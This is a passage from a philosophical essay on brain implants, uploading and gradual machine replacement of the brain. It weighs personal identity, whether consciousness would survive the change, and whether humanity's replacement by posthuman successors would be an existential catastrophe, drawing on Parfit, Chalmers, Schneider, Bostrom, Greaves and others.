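A complete ban on brain implants would have denied Casey Harrell the implant that lets him speak. A ban on enhancement alone would still allow such treatment, but doctors would have to decide whether someone with a slightly below-average memory counted as ill, and companies that could sell only to patients might invest less in devices that patients need. Yacobi wants a global regulator but warns that very strict rules would hold back useful technology and eventually lead to stagnation.

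Enforcement could be much uglier than the rule itself. Confiscating a banned brain implant would require surgery on the person using it. Limits on copying uploads would be limits on reproduction, and governments have a bad record of enforcing those. Under China's one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. An upload who wanted a copy might care about it as much as those women cared about their children.

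People could limit their own changes without state enforcement. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which a person lets trusted others reverse a change if they think she would not have approved of the result beforehand. For example, before her operation, Joan could give her sister the right to have the implant switched off if Joan stopped caring about her Sundays. This might protect her from changes she could not notice in herself. But it would not protect her job, so the people under the most pressure at work would have the strongest reason not to sign.

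A singleton carries a much larger danger. Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. To steer evolution, a singleton must have no external rivals and must prevent any internal challenge to its constitution, and these same conditions could allow a tyranny to last forever. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a personal guess of 5% for the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

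Suppose that permanent tyranny would be exactly as bad as losing humanity to integration, and that a singleton would certainly prevent that loss. Creating one would then be worthwhile only if the risk of it becoming a tyranny was lower than the risk of losing humanity without it. A 5% risk of tyranny would be too high if the risk of losing humanity were 3%, but would look reasonable if it were 33%. Bostrom does not say that anyone should try to create a singleton now, which he describes as a separate question.

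Brain interfaces could themselves help such a regime. Bostrom expects better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to create, and imagines advanced beings using mind-scanning to prove that they will stay loyal to an alliance. A government could use similar tools to find dissidents before they had spoken to anyone. The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) quotes RAND Corporation researchers, who warn that the technology that restores a patient's voice "could become a surveillance tool". *Cognitive frontiers* also lists surveillance and coercion among the risks of everyday neural devices. According to UNESCO's guide, states should not use neurotechnology for social control, but the recommendation is non-binding and unlikely to deter a tyrant.

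A government would struggle to use today's interfaces to oppress people, because researchers have to train the decoder with the wearer's cooperation. Kunz and colleagues, who decoded imagined sentences in 2025, also tested a safeguard against reading private thoughts by accident. The decoder stayed locked until the participant imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. But a government that controlled the software could remove the lock.

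## Whether a person survives gradual replacement by machine parts

Once Joan's conversion is complete, a machine with her voice and memories asks how her mother is. The machine might be conscious but not be Joan, like a newly made person who only seemed to remember her life. Or it might have no experiences at all. Whether Joan has survived is a separate question from whether the machine is conscious, and the loss premise, applied to one person, depends on both.

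### Is it still Joan?

Here, "the same person" means one and the same individual, however much they have changed. Joan at sixty is very unlike Joan at six, but they are one person, whereas identical twins are two people no matter how alike they are.

According to the *psychological view*, which goes back to John Locke, a later person is Joan if a chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects that person to her. She can forget being six and still be the same person, provided she remembers a time when she still remembered it. According to the *bodily view*, Joan lasts as long as a particular living animal does or, in a common variant, as long as her living brain does. If her prostheses preserve her memories and character, the psychological view implies that she survives all her upgrades. On the bodily view, she survives a pacemaker and probably a memory prosthesis, but she no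 longer exists once all the living tissue is gone.

The philosopher Derek Parfit tested both views with imaginary operations in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his "combined spectrum", surgeons replace some proportion of his cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. Replacing none leaves Parfit as he was, and replacing them all produces a copy of Garbo with nothing of Parfit in her. It is hard to believe that a few cells somewhere in between would decide whether he lives or dies. Parfit concluded that, in the middle cases, someone who knew how many cells the surgeons had replaced, and what the resulting person remembered and wanted, would know everything there was to know. Asking whether that person was "really" Parfit would only be asking how to use a word. People who find this incredible usually believe, perhaps without realising it, that a person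 has something like a soul, which cannot be partly present.

In an appendix, Parfit describes a case closer to Joan's. A surgeon has to replace all of a patient's diseased brain with exact duplicates of its parts. He can replace a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations, or he can remove all the old parts in a single operation and then put in the new ones. Many people feel that the patient would survive the hundred operations but not the single one. Yet the patient ends up with the same new brain either way, and Parfit found it hard to believe that so much could depend on whether each new part had spent some time attached to old ones. His argument gives people who accept slow replacement less reason to fear a scan that destroys the brain, but it also gives people who think the scan would kill them a reason to worry about slow replacement.

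### What matters if identity does not

Copying is a problem for the psychological view. If a scan left Joan's brain unharmed, the upload and the woman on the table would both remember her childhood, but they can't both be Joan, because there are two of them.

In Parfit's own example, each half of his brain carries all his memories and character. If surgeons transplant one half into a new body and destroy the other, most people would say that he survives, since patients have lived with half a brain. If the surgeons instead transplant the two halves into different bodies, he can't be both of the people who wake up, and nothing makes him one rather than the other, so strictly speaking he is neither. But his relation to each is the same as his relation to the sole survivor of the first operation, so it would be absurd to regard the double success as death. Parfit inferred that people who care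 about surviving should care whether someone in the future is linked to them by memory, intention and character, rather than whether that person is identical to them.

Direct links of this kind can weaken without breaking the chain. Parfit calls two stages of a life strongly connected if at least half as many direct links hold between them as normally hold from one day to the next. Suppose each of eight upgrades preserves 80% of Joan's links to her earlier self. Every stage is strongly connected to the one before, so a chain runs from the first Joan to the last. But only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the original links remain. On the psychological view the last Joan may be the same person as the first, but most of what Parfit thought important has gone, because he thought direct links mattered more than the chain. Ordinary ageing also weakens direct links, though usually more slowly, and few people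 grieve for their ten-year-old selves as if someone had died.

Parfit's view is hard to accept. Suppose technicians tell Joan that the scan has worked, her upload is already talking happily in the next room, and they will now destroy her brain. If Parfit is right, Joan's situation is about as good as ordinary survival. He admitted that he could not always believe this himself.

### Schneider's warning about merging

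The philosopher Susan Schneider opens *Artificial You* (2019) with an imaginary shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design. According to the Library of Congress (2025), its products include "Human Calculator", which gives customers a genius for mathematics, and "Hive Mind", which lets them experience the thoughts of people they love. Schneider asks how many of these products a customer could buy before the original person ceased to exist.

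Schneider argues against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing, which could continue in different hardware. Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* connects patternism with the idea that the mind is software, which many transhumanists also accept. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Artificial You*, a review of the book, summarises her main objection. A fatally ill person has their body duplicated and their brain uploaded, with its pattern preserved. Schneider maintains that the duplicate is a different individual, so having the same pattern can't be enough to make someone the same person. A patternist might add that the person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which rules out the upload. But this modified theory gives no principled way to distinguish uploading, which a person would not survive, from small enhancements, which they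 presumably would.

Enhancement also changes the pattern. If Joan is her pattern, a shop that rewrites enough of it has replaced her with someone else, even on the theory that was supposed to make merging safe. Schneider concludes that merging with AI may amount to death. She still calls herself a transhumanist in an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, although she doubts that uploading would make anyone immortal.

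Defenders of gradual replacement reply that Joan's prostheses never produce a second Joan, and that no break occurs at which she could have died. The brain already replaces most of its proteins within days or weeks, though most neurons last a lifetime, and nobody thinks this turnover kills people. Kurzweil has long used this kind of argument to defend gradual replacement with machinery.

The reply is effective against the worry about duplicates, but not against the worry about the pattern. The body replaces a protein with another of the same kind, whereas Joan's employer wants her to replace her memory with one that also holds the tax code. A gradual procedure can also still produce duplicates. If her surgeon froze all the tissue he removed and someone later reassembled it, two women would claim to be Joan, one with her original brain and one with the machine replacement. Nor is a change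 safe just because it is gradual, since small doses of poison can kill over time. Still, Schneider has shown only that merging may be death, which gives Joan a good reason to hesitate but doesn't prove that she would die.

### Neurons swapped one by one

If Parfit is right, what matters can survive even when identity is unclear. But memories and intentions of the kind he meant belong to someone who experiences things. The best-known argument that experience would survive is in David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Chalmers defends the principle that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, whatever they are made of, the states each can be in, and the rules by which these states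 and outside inputs determine what happens next. Chalmers specifies it in enough detail to fix everything the system could do or say.

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon system could have exactly the same functional organisation as a conscious person and yet experience nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into such a system by swapping neurons for chips one at a time, with each chip doing exactly what its neuron did.
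3. Along the way, experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade.
4. It would not vanish suddenly.
5. It would not fade while the person went on behaving as before.

*Conclusion:* the silicon system has experiences too, so the supposition was false.

If experience vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch off a person's entire experience, and swapping it back could switch it on again. Surgeons could narrow down the cause by replacing parts of that neuron, until the person's experience depended on a few molecules. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with jumps like this. Chaotic systems don't provide a precedent, because although tiny causes can have huge effects in them, causes of intermediate size still have intermediate effects.

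To show what fading would involve, Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with shouting fans, bright red and yellow uniforms and a throbbing headache. If experience fades, Joe, who is halfway through the replacements, hears a distant rumble, sees pale pink and has only a twinge in his head. But his functional organisation has not changed, so he exclaims at the colours, complains about the noise and seems to believe what he says. Chalmers finds it very implausible that Joe could reason perfectly and still be wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but so does their alertness. Some brain-damaged patients insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Chalmers therefore thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience stays as vivid as ever. He presents this as an argument from plausibility,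 and says that proof is generally unavailable for claims about consciousness.

John Searle described a more frightening version in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As chips replace more of his brain, the patient finds that he is going blind. Doctors hold up a red object, and he wants to cry out that he can't see, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers has a good answer. The patient's horror would be a new mental state, and something in his head would have to correspond to it. But his remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the chips, and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons would have done. He could feel the horror only if thoughts can occur independently of what happens in the brain.

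This answer doesn't rule out a patient who, like Joe, would fail to notice the change. *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel 2010) suggests that introspection could miss a real change in experience if the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front stayed exactly the same. Ned Block objects that Joe isn't healthy, because his capacity to judge his own experience has broken down completely. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because he functions as he always did, but they disagree about whether functioning is enough.

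*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) offers another reply to Chalmers. Suppose a vivid experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and must be made of brain tissue, as water must be made of H₂O. The pattern stays the same while surgeons replace the neurons, but it gradually becomes unclear whether what has the pattern is still a brain. Halfway through, there is no definite fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all. He does not have a faint experience, so nothing fades in Chalmers's sense, and no single neuron makes the difference. Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites like the one about humanity, because he allows that consciousness might come in degrees and rejects the intermediate cases for a separate reason. Mogensen replies that vagueness can defeat the argument anyway. This reply requires controversial assumptions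 about vagueness and about how the brain produces experience, but they are not obviously worse than Chalmers's.

### Theories on which the material might matter

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is high when a system's parts affect one another so thoroughly that the system's effects on itself can't be explained by dividing it into separate parts. Φ depends on how the hardware is physically connected, not on the program it runs. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, point out that standard computers lack the causal structure the theory requires. According to Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, the theory also implies that engineers could easily build highly conscious machines, though these would differ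 from standard computers.

Whether Joan remained conscious would then depend crucially on the wiring. If she had billions of chips, physically connected as her neurons were, she might well remain conscious. If one fast processor calculated what each chip would have done, she would behave the same way but experience almost nothing. Chalmers disagrees about the processor, since he extends his argument even to a single clerk who keeps track of every neuron on paper. Integrated information theory also allows consciousness to change suddenly. Where groups of parts overlap, only the group with the highest Φ is conscious, and a small change in the connections can alter which group that is. The theory is far from established, though, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

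Other critics think that living tissue may be necessary for consciousness. In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes a role from its realiser, the physical structure that fills it. For example, anything that breaks when struck fills the role of fragility, and the realiser is the structure that makes it break. Consciousness might depend on both the brain's computations, which are roles, and the biological mechanisms that carry them out, which are realisers. Block observes that our evidence supports conflicting conclusions. Advanced AI is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles matter most, and the reverse is true if realisers do.

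The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He also disputes the premise that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons by diffusing through their membranes. A chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so a neuron's signals are hard to separate from the processes that keep it alive. Seth concludes that with brains it may be impossible to separate "what they do from what they are", and that we can learn little about the real world by imagining otherwise. Schwitzgebel agrees that perhaps only another neuron could replace a neuron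 exactly.

If so, the fading qualia argument doesn't apply to any chips that people could build. But it doesn't follow that a brain with imperfect chips would be unconscious. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Another reply, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can draw a convincing limit. Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that finds its own energy, builds its own spare parts and repairs its own shell. It would maintain itself much as organisms do, although not at the level of chemistry. He adds that in a universe with about a trillion galaxies, it would be odd if only creatures with neurons like ours were conscious. That makes it doubtful that consciousness requires the exact details of human biology, but silicon might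 still lack something that all conscious creatures share.

Bekkers and Ciaunica reject uploading outright. In their view, conscious experience is fundamental, and only things that continually produce themselves can be subjects of it. They compare an upload to a simulated kidney, which filters no blood. Few scientists accept their theory of reality, and the comparison works better against some machines than others. A dialysis machine does filter blood. Similarly, a prosthesis that replaces part of Joan's brain does more than simulate that part, because the rest of her brain receives and uses its signals. The two sides disagree about whether producing consciousness is like filtering blood, which many materials can do.

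### Parts that work better than neurons

Even if Chalmers is right about everything, Joan can't take much comfort from his argument, because it covers only parts that do exactly what the old ones did. He says that his principle does not apply to a replacement that changes the brain's organisation. A person whose brain consists of perfect duplicates behaves just as she would have without them, so she prepares tax returns no better than before. Such parts might suit a patient with a dying hippocampus, but they would not help Joan compete with Mark, and no employer would pay extra for them.

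Parts that help Joan win promotions work differently from the brain tissue they replace. They may store more than a hippocampus, skip the step at which she used to get bored, or pass a result to her next device without involving the rest of her. Each one changes her functional organisation, and after enough of them she may no longer have the kind of mind that Chalmers's argument covers. Bostrom describes the extreme case, in which people rent one mental module after another.

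Uploads that differ only in running faster are a partial exception. If every component ran a thousand times as fast but did the same things in the same order, the organisation might count as unchanged, and the upload would have a large advantage at work. But once uploads compete with one another, exact copies of human minds running at the same speed have no advantage over each other, and modified designs can overtake them.

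Changing how a mind works does not always threaten consciousness. Children's brains change enormously as they grow up, and learning to read rewires part of the visual cortex. But Chalmers's argument does not establish which changes are safe, and its best objection to fading may not apply when a mind's functions change. Joe's case seemed absurd because his experience faded while everything he did and thought stayed the same. If Joan's upgrades change how she thinks, her experience could fade along with some of the functions that supported it, as it does when she falls asleep, while other functions keep her working. She might notice this and complain, depending on whether the upgrades had also changed the parts of her mind she would use to notice it.

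### Why her word might not settle it

Joan's surgeon would ask her how she felt. Some people with brain stimulators have reported feeling unlike themselves, so patients can evidently notice some changes. But as Schwitzgebel points out, if her replacement parts preserved the processes that lead her to speak, she would say she felt fine whether or not she was conscious. An upload with Joan's memories would likewise insist that it was Joan, even if the bodily view were true and she had died during the procedure.

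A complaint would be more informative than reassurance. If Joan said that her colours had gone grey, her surgeon would have some reason to believe her. But commercial pressure could make this evidence less reliable, because a company that received many such complaints would redesign its device until they stopped. It might do this by restoring the colours or by altering whatever made people report the loss, and its customers would sound equally satisfied either way.

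Schneider has proposed a *chip test* for the problem. Doctors temporarily suppress one region of a person's brain, have a chip take over its function, and ask her to attend to her experience. If the region normally supports vision and she finds that she sees as vividly as before, she concludes that the chip can support conscious vision. If she sees less vividly, the chip might still be suitable, because the connections could be faulty.

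Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) argue in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* that Schneider's chip test has an "audience problem". The test is meant for people who suspect that a system could show every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious, but they should also suspect that a chip could produce a sincere-sounding report of vivid colour without any experience of colour. People who would trust the report probably didn't need the test. Chalmers describes nearly the same experiment, in which a switch moves control back and forth between brain tissue and an exactly matching chip. He sees no point in performing it because "we know what the result will be", which is that the person will report no change.

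The chip test could be more useful for parts that are *not* exact duplicates, which are the ones competition favours. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can often point correctly to objects they say they can't see. If a chip gave Joan similarly accurate vision without the experience of seeing, she might be able to tell her doctors, as long as the rest of her brain was still alive and working normally. But suppose the doctors test the ten regions that make up her brain, one at a time, and every chip passes. Nine-tenths of her brain was living tissue in each test, so the results don't show what would happen if all ten chips were in use together, when no living tissue would be left to judge them.

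Schneider also developed the AI Consciousness Test with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. Testers keep an AI from learning what humans say about consciousness, then ask it questions such as "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" If it readily grasps ideas like body-swapping or life after death, they infer that it is drawing on its own experiences. Udell and Schwitzgebel think this test has an audience problem too. The test would not help with Joan's upload, because the upload remembers decades of human conversation and probably stories about body-swapping.

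Researchers could examine how the system works instead of asking it. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues look for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. The more of these features an upload had, the more likely it would be to have experiences. But Seth notes that their method assumes the right computations are enough for consciousness, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks living tissue is necessary.

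Other researchers hope to improve their measures of consciousness gradually, as physicists did with thermometers. Early investigators could check a thermometer only against their own sense of hot and cold, but they used each to correct the other until thermometers were much more reliable than touch. Consciousness researchers could start with signs that accompany experience in healthy adults. Candidates include the ability to learn that one event predicts another that follows after a short gap, and a burst of widespread brain activity about 300 milliseconds after something appears. Researchers could fairly easily give the learning test to a machine, but nobody knows what would correspond to the burst in a brain made of chips that work differently from neurons. Schwitzgebel thinks the approach might succeed in the long run, but he expects companies to have made thousands or millions of machines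 whose consciousness is open to dispute by then.

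## Whether the loss of humanity would be an existential catastrophe

Suppose that in a thousand years no biological humans remain, because everyone's descendants changed as Joan did. Whether the catastrophe premise is right that this would be a disaster depends mainly on what replaced them.

In one outcome, the successors are conscious and flourishing. They have friends, play music, argue about philosophy and are mostly glad to be alive. In another, they are conscious but joyless, and spend all their time on the drudgery that Bostrom imagined in 2004. In a third, machines run a very rich economy but experience nothing. An observer might struggle to tell these machines from the flourishing successors.

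### Three outcomes by four standards

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, would not count even becoming the unconscious machines as human extinction, because intelligent life from Earth would continue. It could still be a *flawed realisation*, in which humanity reaches nearly the limit of what technology can do but makes poor use of it. The flaw has to be dismal, meaning only a small part of the possible value is achieved, and irremediable, meaning nobody can feasibly put things right later. His examples include a civilisation of machines without consciousness and a population of minds "far less happy than they could have been". He adds that even a future full of very happy minds might lack some other crucial ingredient.

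Ord judges whether something is an existential catastrophe by its effect on humanity's long-term potential. He focuses on humanity because, as Convergence Analysis quotes him, humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument. Flourishing successors who also responded to moral reasons and argument would therefore count as humanity. Joyless workers might count too, but their potential would have been wasted. Unconscious machines are harder to classify, since a machine might follow a moral argument without feeling anything, but being replaced by them would fairly clearly be an existential catastrophe. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* lists, among futures that have gone permanently wrong, those in which people deliberately replace themselves with something they didn't realise was much less valuable, such as machines incapable of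 feeling.

The simplest standard is whether *Homo sapiens* survives. The last column uses normative extinction, which Torres described in Salon (2023) and which depends on whether our successors have what they ought to have. The table assumes that each outcome lasts.

| Outcome | Bostrom's 2013 definition | Ord's definition | Survival of the species | Normative extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
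| Conscious and flourishing | No catastrophe, unless something crucial is missing | No catastrophe, if they are moral agents | Catastrophe | No, unless they lack something else they ought to have |
| Conscious but joyless | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Yes, if successors ought to enjoy their lives |
| Unconscious | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Yes, if successors ought to be conscious |

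The species standard is the only one on which replacement by the flourishing successors is automatically a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) treats this as a reason to reject the standard. In her view, human extinction would be a special loss because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to raise their own standard of living and perhaps settle other planets. If our successors had both properties, their replacing us need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She also allows that unconscious machines could take over without catastrophe, provided they went on to create many other beings with good lives.

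Greaves prefers to define the concept by expected value, the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Roughly, an event is an existential catastrophe if

V(before) − V(after) > α × [V(before) − V(extinct)].

Here V(extinct) is the expected value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly, and α is a large fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.9.

Suppose the future is now worth 100, extinction would make it worth 0, and α is 0.5, so a loss must exceed 50 to count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares only about well-being might give the flourishing successors 110, the joyless workers 5 and the unconscious machines 0. For her, the workers and the unconscious machines are catastrophes, and the flourishing successors are a slight improvement. (If the workers were miserable, their score would be negative, which is worse than extinction.) Someone else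 might care so much about humanity itself that she gives the flourishing successors only 40. By the same definition, she would consider them an existential catastrophe too.

Greaves allows for this second person's view, since she accepts that a big enough loss of something other than well-being could in principle count as an existential catastrophe. She also allows for the view of the enthusiast who gives the successors 250. For the enthusiast, the change would be an *existential eucatastrophe*, a term Greaves takes from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event roughly as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Human enhancement is one of her possible examples. The definition helps people keep track of what they disagree about, but it doesn't determine which numbers they should use.

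### Whose values the definitions contain

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the usual definitions of existential risk reflect the values of a small group. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism seeks the greatest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism holds that in some situations effects on the far future determine what people should do now. They point out that Bostrom's original definition puts a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

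Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience if most minds run on computers. The second figure is 10²⁰ times the first. Someone who accepted these figures and cared only about the total years of good life would have to conclude that humans who filled the galaxies but stayed biological forever had wasted almost all of their potential.

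Few people hold this view. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they worry that its supporters might decide which risks everyone else has to run. They also object to Ord's definition, which seems more neutral because it leaves "potential" open. They argue that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first saying what that potential is.

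They recommend separating the study of extinction from the ethics of what would be lost, since people with very different values can agree that extinction is worth avoiding. This works well for an asteroid but badly for integration, because people disagree about whether a world of uploads would be an extinction at all. Researchers could define extinction as the end of *Homo sapiens*, but that would put flourishing successors in the same category as an asteroid strike. That definition also contains a value judgment, although more people might share it. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) criticises Bostrom from the opposite direction, calling his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit".

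### The case for keeping humanity

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) argues that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. A curator who burned a good painting to make room for a slightly better one would be treating the painting as if only the amount of value it held mattered. Cohen also felt a more personal attachment to a worn pencil eraser that he had used for decades and did not want to swap for a new one. If he is right, people have reason to preserve humanity because it is valuable and already exists, even if its successors would be better.

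Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He bases this on human capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make and appreciate art. On his view, the right response to something with final value is to help it continue. This gives people a reason to prevent extinction without obliging them to create as many happy people as possible.

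In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study humans and conclude that it would be better to remove them. Williams thinks the only question left for a human would be which side she was on. He denies that this loyalty is like racism, because most people accept "she's a human being" as a reason to help a stranger, whereas racists usually offer a further reason why race matters. He also doesn't believe in a cosmic point of view from which humans might turn out to be unimportant.

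Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) argues against radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what any human can now do. Agar thinks some experiences and ways of living have value for members of one species but not for those of another. Radically enhanced successors may therefore flourish by their own standards without giving humans a reason to become like them. For example, if a woman values Sundays with her mother and her successors value merging with ten thousand other minds, it isn't obvious why their satisfaction should console her.

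Frick's argument gives the least support to the view that flourishing successors would be a catastrophe, because they could have every capacity he lists. Some other arguments against extinction that Torres describes also give this view little support. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that morality has a place in the physical world only because of humans, since only they can take responsibility for their actions, but conscious successors could do this too. On another view, extinction would be bad because it would leave important projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, but conscious successors might be better at physics than we are.

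Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, describes the future of humanity as a network of shared projects and emphasises continuity with the past. Gradual integration might preserve this continuity quite well, because each generation would take up its parents' work, whereas machines built in a factory to replace us might not care about it. But these projects include the hope that our grandchildren will one day have grandchildren of their own to care about, and uploads that multiply by copying themselves might not have grandchildren in any sense Adams would recognise.

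Cohen's argument is harder to answer, though he accepted that a large enough improvement can outweigh the reason to keep existing things. It is also unclear what his principle would preserve, since everyone now alive will be dead in about 130 years unless medicine changes dramatically. It would have to protect either the line of descent, which integration continues, or the human way of life, which has always been changing. Cohen's defenders could reply that people mourn when a language dies out, even though languages are always changing too.

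Williams's question loses some of its force when no aliens are involved. Joan's successors are her descendants, and someone loyal to her own kind might well include them. The title of Bostrom's 2008 essay *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* suggests a different reply to Agar, based on a comparison with childhood. A child of six may think that a life without toys isn't worth living, but she would be wrong to refuse to grow up. Still, she can ask her parents what adulthood is like, and there are no posthumans for us to ask.

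### The case for accepting successors

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers critics who fear that enhancement would undermine human dignity. He thinks posthumans could have dignity without taking away ours. He also points out that cancer, malaria and dementia are natural, so people shouldn't accept something merely because it is natural. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might think people today are already posthuman.

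*The Reversal Test* (2006), by Bostrom and Ord, proposes a way to detect bias towards the status quo. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence should ask whether it would also be bad to lower it. If she says yes to both, she needs to explain why the present level is the best. In a second version of the test, a pollutant is about to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors can cancel the effect with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the pollutant disappears, and the therapy will now make people more intelligent than they were originally. Hardly anyone would want to prevent this, which suggests that people never thought the original level was ideal.

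Applying the test to integration means asking whether it would be better if people were less mechanical than they are now. Lowering the mechanical share would mean removing pacemakers and cochlear implants. So there is nothing ideal about the present share, and raising it may well be an improvement. But the test doesn't show that the best share is 100%, because an increase can help up to a point and do harm beyond it. Cohen can also meet the demand for an explanation by saying that we have a special reason to preserve existing things, so a change in either direction destroys something worth keeping. Bostrom and Ord would suspect that this merely restates the bias as a principle, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter.

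John Harris, in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), says he is glad that our ape ancestors lacked the power or imagination to preserve themselves at our expense. The economist Robin Hanson similarly points out in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of uploads, that people in earlier ages would have found much of modern life strange or repugnant. Descendants have always differed from their ancestors, so people who object to strange successors should explain why that change ought to stop with us.

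This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants the future to look like the present. But Harris's gladness proves little, because any successors who valued their own existence would be glad that humans had not prevented it, however much they had lost. The apes would not share his gladness if they could judge the matter. Changes also differ in size. A modern reader can still understand Homer's story of a father begging for his son's body. If successors could not understand it because they no longer loved or mourned anyone, it would be misleading to call the change one more step like those before it.

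Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that people should bring about their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial beings. He holds that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves. He thinks it plausible that people will be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, and that such beings could have better lives than humans. Torres classes this view as pro-extinctionism, and maintains that belief in a digital future for humanity is widespread in the technology sector.

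Shiller's proposal depends heavily on whether the new beings would be conscious. Suppose a future with humans is worth 100, and a world of the new beings would be worth 150 if they were conscious and nothing if they weren't. Replacing humanity then has the higher expected value only if the probability that they are conscious is above two-thirds. Nobody can justify that much confidence that machines which don't yet exist would be conscious. Waiting would also be sensible, because humans could create the artificial beings later, when they knew more, but could not reverse their own extinction. Bostrom argues in general terms for keeping options open, since our present understanding of what is valuable may be confused.

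Shiller also has to explain who would be worse off if people never made the artificial beings, since those beings would never have existed. He can reply that a world can be better without being better for anyone in particular, which many philosophers accept and many others don't. People who want to let integration run its course can rely on a much weaker claim than Shiller's. They can say that flourishing successors would be good enough, without claiming that humans have a duty to make way for them.

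Cohen, Williams and Agar make it reasonable to think that something precious would be lost even in the best outcome. But the catastrophe premise is true only if humanity's own continuation accounts for most of the value the future could have had, so that nothing flourishing successors did over millions of years would make up for the loss. A person may believe this, but none of the three arguments establishes it.

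### If everyone chose it

Joan agreed to every upgrade. If all her contemporaries and descendants did the same, and nobody died prematurely, humanity might seem to have simply decided to become something else.

How much this matters depends on why extinction is bad. On what Torres calls an *equivalence view*, human extinction is bad only to the extent that it causes suffering and cuts lives short. If everyone voluntarily decided not to have children, the resulting extinction would not be bad on this view. *Further-loss views* hold that the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". So consent may remove the whole problem on an equivalence view, but it does not remove the further losses.

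Torres holds an equivalence view, which makes Torres's campaign against merging with AI a little surprising. On an equivalence view, there would be nothing wrong with an entirely voluntary and painless merger. Torres's objection must therefore be that the merger wouldn't be voluntary and painless, which fits the prediction that an elite will merge while the majority dies. But Torres would have little reason to object to Joan becoming an upload if she really wanted to and knew what she was doing.

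Joan may not understand what she is agreeing to. If merging is death, as Schneider says it may be, Joan wrongly expects to survive the operation. The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which begins with an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all love it, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you try it. They may love it only because becoming vampires changed what they care about. You can infer from their enthusiasm that you would probably be content afterwards, but not whether the life would be good by the standards you have now.

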